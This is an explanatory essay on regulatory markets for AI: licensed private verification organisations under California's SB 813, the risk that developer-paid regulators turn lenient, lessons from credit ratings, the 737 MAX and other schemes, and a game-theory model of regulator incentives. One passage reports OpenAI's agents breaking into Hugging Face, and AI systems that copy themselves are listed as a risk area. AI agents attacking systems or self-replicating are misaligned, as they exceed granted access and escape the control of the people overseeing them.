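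In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman describe a fuller version of the IVO model, in which government defines outcomes for areas such as biological risk, child safety and AI systems that copy themselves. But their listed grounds for revoking a licence are a misleading plan, compromised independence and obsolete methods, not bad results. Leaving out results may be realistic for catastrophes too rare to count, but it makes the licence depend even more on how well officials understand the methods.

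SB 813 allows any number of IVOs to compete but has no limits on market share and no rules to make switching easier. An IVO will also compete with auditors who never apply for the designation, and with the option of having no audit. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have created the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. This change took California a little further from Clark and Hadfield's design, because in 2019 they had recommended a new oversight body for a pilot scheme.

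### Who pays, and what the public learns

An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the IVO must not depend on that company operationally. Evaluators of frontier models may find this independence hard to achieve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A regulator with a large income could pay for its own credits, but it might still need the developer's models.

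Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, its governance and changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted report for five years. The law does not require the report to include assessment results, so readers may not learn how a particular model performed.

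Developers can also arrange outside scrutiny without any such law. Anthropic in October 2026 and OpenAI in November gave outside evaluators access by agreement. In such agreements, the company and the evaluator set the terms, and the evaluator has no government licence to lose. Such agreements may produce better tests, and an evaluator with experience inside a laboratory would be a strong applicant for a licence. But the developer still decides whether to let outsiders in at all, and Hadfield and Clark want that decided by law.

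The European Union has instead built up public expertise. Stan reports that it appointed 60 independent experts to the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026. A panel like this could serve as the expert group in the bioweapons example if the EU ever decided to license private regulators.

### Demand without compulsion

Hadfield and Freedman argue that much of the legal basis for demand already exists. A developer facing a lawsuit would be in a stronger position if a licensed IVO had verified its model. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and large customers could refuse to buy from unverified ones. Governments could also make verification a condition of entering their markets, which would bring back something close to compulsory purchase, and they could accept IVOs licensed by any country in a trusted network.

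Under SB 813, an audit gives a developer modest help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill that would go further. Courts would presume that a developer that submitted to verification had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have to rebut that presumption. The proposal Fathom originally promoted in California also offered companies liability protection for compliance.

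Stronger protection would give developers more reason to hire an IVO, but it would also make it harder for injured people to win lawsuits. That might be fair if verification reliably meant that a model was safe. Without a required outcome, a developer could gain the protection by passing a test that the IVO designed and the developer chose.

Liability is also a poor source of demand for IVOs in Hadfield and Clark's frontier example. A company can lose no more in court than it owns, and a biological attack could do far more damage than any developer could pay for. The developer would therefore have too little reason to spend money on preventing an attack or to pay for a demanding IVO. A legal duty to hire a regulator would apply regardless of how much the company could lose.

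## Whether private regulators would stay independent and be properly overseen

Private regulators would be chosen and paid by the companies they regulate. Suppose two licensed regulators test AI models for the same danger. One runs a six-week test that sometimes delays a launch, and the other runs a one-week test that rarely does. If the government can't tell which test is better, developers have a strong commercial reason to hire the second regulator, and the first must shorten its test or lose business, even if nobody takes a bribe. This pressure is greatest for rare catastrophes, because results are hardest to measure there.

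Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might not stay independent. They note that companies already capture government regulators, getting them to serve the industry instead of the public, through corruption, lobbying, campaign finance, overlapping professional networks, and control of the information that officials need. A regulatory market adds another layer between government and industry, and private regulators competing for companies' business might help those companies cheat on the government's goals.

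Hadfield and Clark want safety staff to leave AI companies and found private regulators. This would bring in expertise, but it would also create the overlapping networks they warn about, adding to the risk that regulators won't be independent. A founder who still owns shares in their old company might have to judge a model that former colleagues built there.

### The replies

Hadfield and Clark answer that a government can revoke the licence of a regulator that skimps on its work to win business. Rival regulators would have a reason to expose it because they would lose customers to it. Having several regulators would also give officials more than one source of data and expertise, and watching five or ten regulators should be easier than watching 1,000 AI companies.

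Revoking a regulator's license works only if someone notices that it is skimping on oversight, so much depends on whether rival regulators would expose it. But most evidence of leniency would be in a client's confidential test results, which a rival could not see. A rival that did expose a lenient regulator might not gain much, because clients who wanted leniency would look for it elsewhere. Rivals would be more useful as critics of each other's published methods. The argument about data is stronger, at least where regulators must report the same figures in the same form, because officials could then ask why one regulator's clients were doing worse.

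In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark admit, as they did not in April 2023, that the model works only if governments are willing to regulate the private regulators, and that it "cannot fix a lack of political will". They mention the concern that countries like the United States, which leads the world in AI, will be unwilling or unable to restrain the industry. Fees would cover part of the cost of regulation, but governments would still have to fund oversight of the regulators.

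The 2019 and April 2023 texts mention another reason for governments to spend too little on oversight. A country can save money by relying on another country's, and if enough countries do so, nobody oversees the regulators properly. Governments might also interfere too much. After a well-publicised accident, legislators might start dictating methods, and companies that expected this would have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.

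Hadfield and Clark agree with their critics that a badly overseen market would fail, but disagree with them about how likely good oversight is. The record of earlier schemes is relevant to that question.

### Credit ratings and aircraft

In 2019 Clark and Hadfield examined two failures. The first involved credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Meanwhile, American financial rules came to depend on ratings. A company that wanted to sell bonds to banks or pension funds needed a good rating from an agency it was paying.

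Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's gave a bond issue by Orange County, California, their highest rating a few months before the county filed for bankruptcy in 1994. In 2008, entire classes of mortgage securities fell from the top rating to junk almost overnight. Clark and Hadfield also cite research finding that, after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings and damaged its reputation, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This is the behavior we would expect if the objection to regulatory markets is right.

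Clark and Hadfield blame weak oversight and weak competition for the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had shielded approved agencies from lawsuits over their accuracy, and a 2006 law gave the SEC more power over them but barred it from regulating their ratings or methods. Moody's and S&P dominated the market, and so many rules relied on their ratings that the government could not credibly threaten to withdraw its approval. The agencies were not fully protected from legal action. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion, and Moody's in 2017 about $864 million, to settle government claims over their pre-crisis ratings. But these settlements came seven and nine years after the crash, which made them a poor substitute for supervision.

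The credit rating case is more worrying for regulatory markets than Hadfield and Clark suggest, because even counting defaults would not have revealed careless ratings in time. Officials could have compared how often bonds with the same rating defaulted. But few highly rated mortgage securities defaulted while house prices were rising, so careful and careless ratings would have had similar records. A required default rate would have exposed the problem only when the crisis came.

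The other failure was Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety certification to manufacturers. Under an older arrangement, the manufacturer paid the engineers who did this work, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under the newer one, a unit inside the company chose and managed them. Government inspectors found problems with both arrangements, so having the engineers report directly to the FAA was not enough to prevent problems.

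The FAA also supervised the delegated work badly. A 2012 investigation confirmed that FAA managers had overruled staff who wanted to remove an administrator of Boeing's unit. A 2015 inquiry found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did work on the agency's behalf, but had reviewed the work of only 9 of them in a year.

Clark and Hadfield argue that an independent regulator would have done better. They imagine one or more manufacturers turning their safety staff into a separate company. The FAA would hold this company to a goal, such as guaranteeing that typical pilots could learn to fly a new aircraft within a day. The company's staff would not have had Boeing managers telling them to hurry. But Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the new company would have depended on it for most of its American business.

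The Boeing case also weakens the argument that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing 1,000 companies. The FAA delegated authority to a unit within Boeing and had an office dedicated to that unit, but still failed to supervise it. Having fewer organisations to oversee helps only if the agency has enough inspectors and its managers support them.

In 2020, after two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the people who certify aircraft on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's manufacturing and also cited ineffective FAA oversight, so the agency's supervision was still weak five years after the crashes.

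### Medical devices and lawyers

Clark and Hadfield found the Medical Device Single Audit Program more promising. Its five member countries, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, all accept the same audit, done by a private organisation that the manufacturer pays. Officials authorise the auditors and watch some audits in person. An auditor that captured one government would still have to deceive the other four.

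The program grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditors. That growth is poor evidence that the audits were good, because Canada had announced that from 2019 it would require manufacturers selling all but the lowest-risk devices there to use the program. The figures do support another part of Hadfield and Clark's design, the idea that a firm legal deadline can quickly create demand for private regulation.

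The program offers little evidence about whether private regulators would compete by being lenient. Governments decide what the auditors check, often using ISO 13485, a private standard for quality management. Auditors that can't choose the requirements have fewer ways to be lenient, though they can still check carelessly. Clark and Hadfield said in 2019 that it was too early to judge whether the program worked, and the number of participants doesn't show whether devices became safer. In February 2026 the United States increased its reliance on private standards by making ISO 13485 part of its own rules for device makers, a step Hadfield and Clark might regard as another democratic deficit.

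The regulation of legal services in England and Wales comes closest to the full proposal. A 2007 law created the Legal Services Board, which approves and oversees the regulators of lawyers but does not regulate lawyers itself. The law sets the regulatory objectives, and the board can seek to cancel a regulator's authorisation. There were nine approved regulators when Clark and Hadfield wrote the paper.

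Individual lawyers could seldom realistically switch between regulators. Most regulators had grown out of professional bodies and still tied regulation to a professional title, so a solicitor who preferred the barristers' regulator would have had to qualify as a barrister. New kinds of legal business entered the market and satisfied more of their customers, but the regulators changed little. Clark and Hadfield conclude that a government has to design for switching from the start, because approving several regulators does not make them compete.

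The English scheme has too little competition to show whether competition makes regulators lenient, but it does show how hard it can be to discipline a regulator. An independent review for the board found in 2024 that the Solicitors Regulation Authority had not acted effectively before the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with about £60 million of clients' money missing. The board could criticise the authority and order changes, but it could hardly close the only body that regulates solicitors. The scheme guards well against underfunded oversight, because the regulators pay for the board through a levy and its budget does not compete with schools and hospitals for public money.

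### Paying regulators to be vigilant

None of these governments paid private regulators according to what they caught. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The-Anh Han study such payments in *Both eyes open* using evolutionary game theory, which models players who gradually copy whoever is doing better.

In their model, AI companies race to develop a new capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Some companies always do the safety work, some never do, and some do it only when they see that their regulator is high-quality. Regulators choose whether to be high-quality or low-quality. In the main example, being high-quality costs a regulator one unit of profit and gives it a 60 percent chance of catching a company that skips safety work. A low-quality regulator never catches any. When a regulator catches a company, it makes the company slow down.

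The government sets the regulators' incentives but is not a player. It can offer a bounty, paying a regulator only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Or it can offer a "vigilant incentive", paying the regulator for each company it oversees but taking the money back if the government finds unsafe behaviour the regulator missed. Both payments are worth 1.2 units in the main example.

Bounties fail because companies behave safely when they see a high-quality regulator. That regulator then catches nobody, earns no bounty and ends up one unit worse off than a low-quality one. Regulators learn to stop investing in quality, and the companies go back to taking risks. A larger bounty would not help, because a good regulator would still have nobody to catch.

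Under the vigilant incentive, the same good regulator receives 1.2 units and keeps 0.2 after paying one unit for its better methods. The low-quality regulator misses the unsafe companies, so it loses its entire payment. Any payment above one unit therefore makes quality worthwhile, provided that companies respond to it. Even then, some regulators become complacent when all the companies are safe, which lets unsafe behaviour return.

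Bova and his co-authors also compare the market with a government agency that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The agency deters more unsafe behaviour, but they still prefer the market because the agency also holds companies back when society would benefit from taking the risk, whereas private regulators stop investing if they cannot change what companies do. They say overregulation is no longer an important concern when an accident would hurt many people outside the company, so the market has less of an advantage in those cases. The model therefore seems to support using an agency for biological weapons, unless private regulators are better at finding the danger. Hadfield and Clark believe they would be, but the model assumes that both are equally good at it.

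The result also depends on the assumption that companies do not choose their regulator. This leaves out the main objection to regulatory markets, which is that a regulator could win customers by being lenient. The authors say they do not model capture, and they expect that companies in a real market would pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably.

Companies must also be able to see how good their regulator is before they decide how safe to be. The government, in turn, must find out what the regulators miss. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, a low-quality regulator would keep its payment nine times out of ten, so the payment would have to exceed ten units, instead of one, to make high quality worthwhile. The government might discover no misses involving a danger that has never caused an accident unless it tested the models itself.

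Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be funded by fees from clients, not government payments. A government could create a similar incentive by requiring each regulator to pay a deposit and keeping it if officials found that it had missed a serious problem. That would cost taxpayers less, but it would discourage small organisations from entering the market.

### What governments would have to build

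In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto held a workshop for 33 experts to work out how a government could put regulatory markets into practice. Hadfield, the institute's first director, presented the idea there. In *How AI regulation can drive Canada's economic future* (The Hill Times, 2025), she writes that the participants came from government, large technology companies, AI testing firms, civil society and universities.

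The Schwartz Reisman Institute published the findings in 2025 as *Co-Designing Regulatory Markets*. According to the institute's summary, *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, governments need clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster ways to oversee private regulators, and the market needs licensing systems, guidance and insurance. The participants proposed pilot projects to test the approach and improve the tools for licensing and evaluation.

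Most of these obstacles concern the government's side of the scheme. Private regulators are meant to make up for officials' lack of expertise, yet the workshop found that officials need expertise and clear goals before the market can start. A pilot could help, especially if officials retested some systems and compared their results with the private regulator's.

The institute's example of progress in Canada is much less demanding. The telecommunications company TELUS worked with a private firm, Armilla AI, to evaluate a customer service tool for performance, robustness, bias and fairness. This shows that companies can buy such services. But TELUS chose to have the evaluation, so the example gives little evidence of how an evaluator would treat a client that had to hire one and wanted an easy test. Fathom ran a separate workshop on independent verification organisations in Paris in February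 2026. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, the panels discussed the state of AI testing and the incentives that might help the market grow.

### Who should choose the regulator

The objection to letting companies choose their regulators matters more now that legislators have taken up the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this and similar plans because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

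Insurers may not be ready for that role. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things. Insurers would therefore need inspectors too. If insurers hired the inspectors, developers would no longer choose who tested their models, so the two proposals could work together. But neither insurers nor their inspectors would have enough at stake in a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

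A government could also assign regulators to companies. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested something similar in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a randomised trial published in 2013, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Auditors became much less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending the factories' choice of auditor. It is also easier to recheck a pollution reading than an estimate of the risk that an AI model will help a terrorist.

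Having the government assign companies to regulators would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to attract investment. The government could restore some competition by assigning more companies to the regulators that performed best in its own checks. Regulators would then compete on quality as judged by the government, rather than on price and convenience for clients.

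Money can compromise evaluators even before a compulsory market exists. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small and can easily come to depend on income from the AI companies they evaluate. Hadfield and Clark could reply that requiring companies to buy regulatory services would bring evaluators more clients and let them grow. This is a good reply for hiring software, which has many vendors, but a weak one for frontier models, which have very few developers.

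The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, is concerned about what assessors examine as well as who pays them. In its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people and "do more to protect AI companies than people". They cite New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

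Hadfield and Clark have a partial answer. A regulatory market would need a limit on how unequal the results of a bias audit may be, whereas New York makes employers publish the results but sets no limit. They have no answer to the problem of scope, because the legislators who set the limit would also decide which tools the law covers, and employers would lobby them about both.

Fathom has moved away from part of Hadfield and Clark's original design, in which the frontier example is both compulsory and competitive. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom supports compulsory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for harm to people and property, but it concedes that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one".

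Governments can evaluate advanced AI themselves, support private auditors, or do both, as Stein and Gandhi (2024) describe in *Public vs Private Bodies*. A public body that tested a sample of the models approved by private regulators could find some of the regulators' mistakes before anyone was hurt. It would need engineers and access to the models, and it would have to keep testing even in years when it found nothing wrong.
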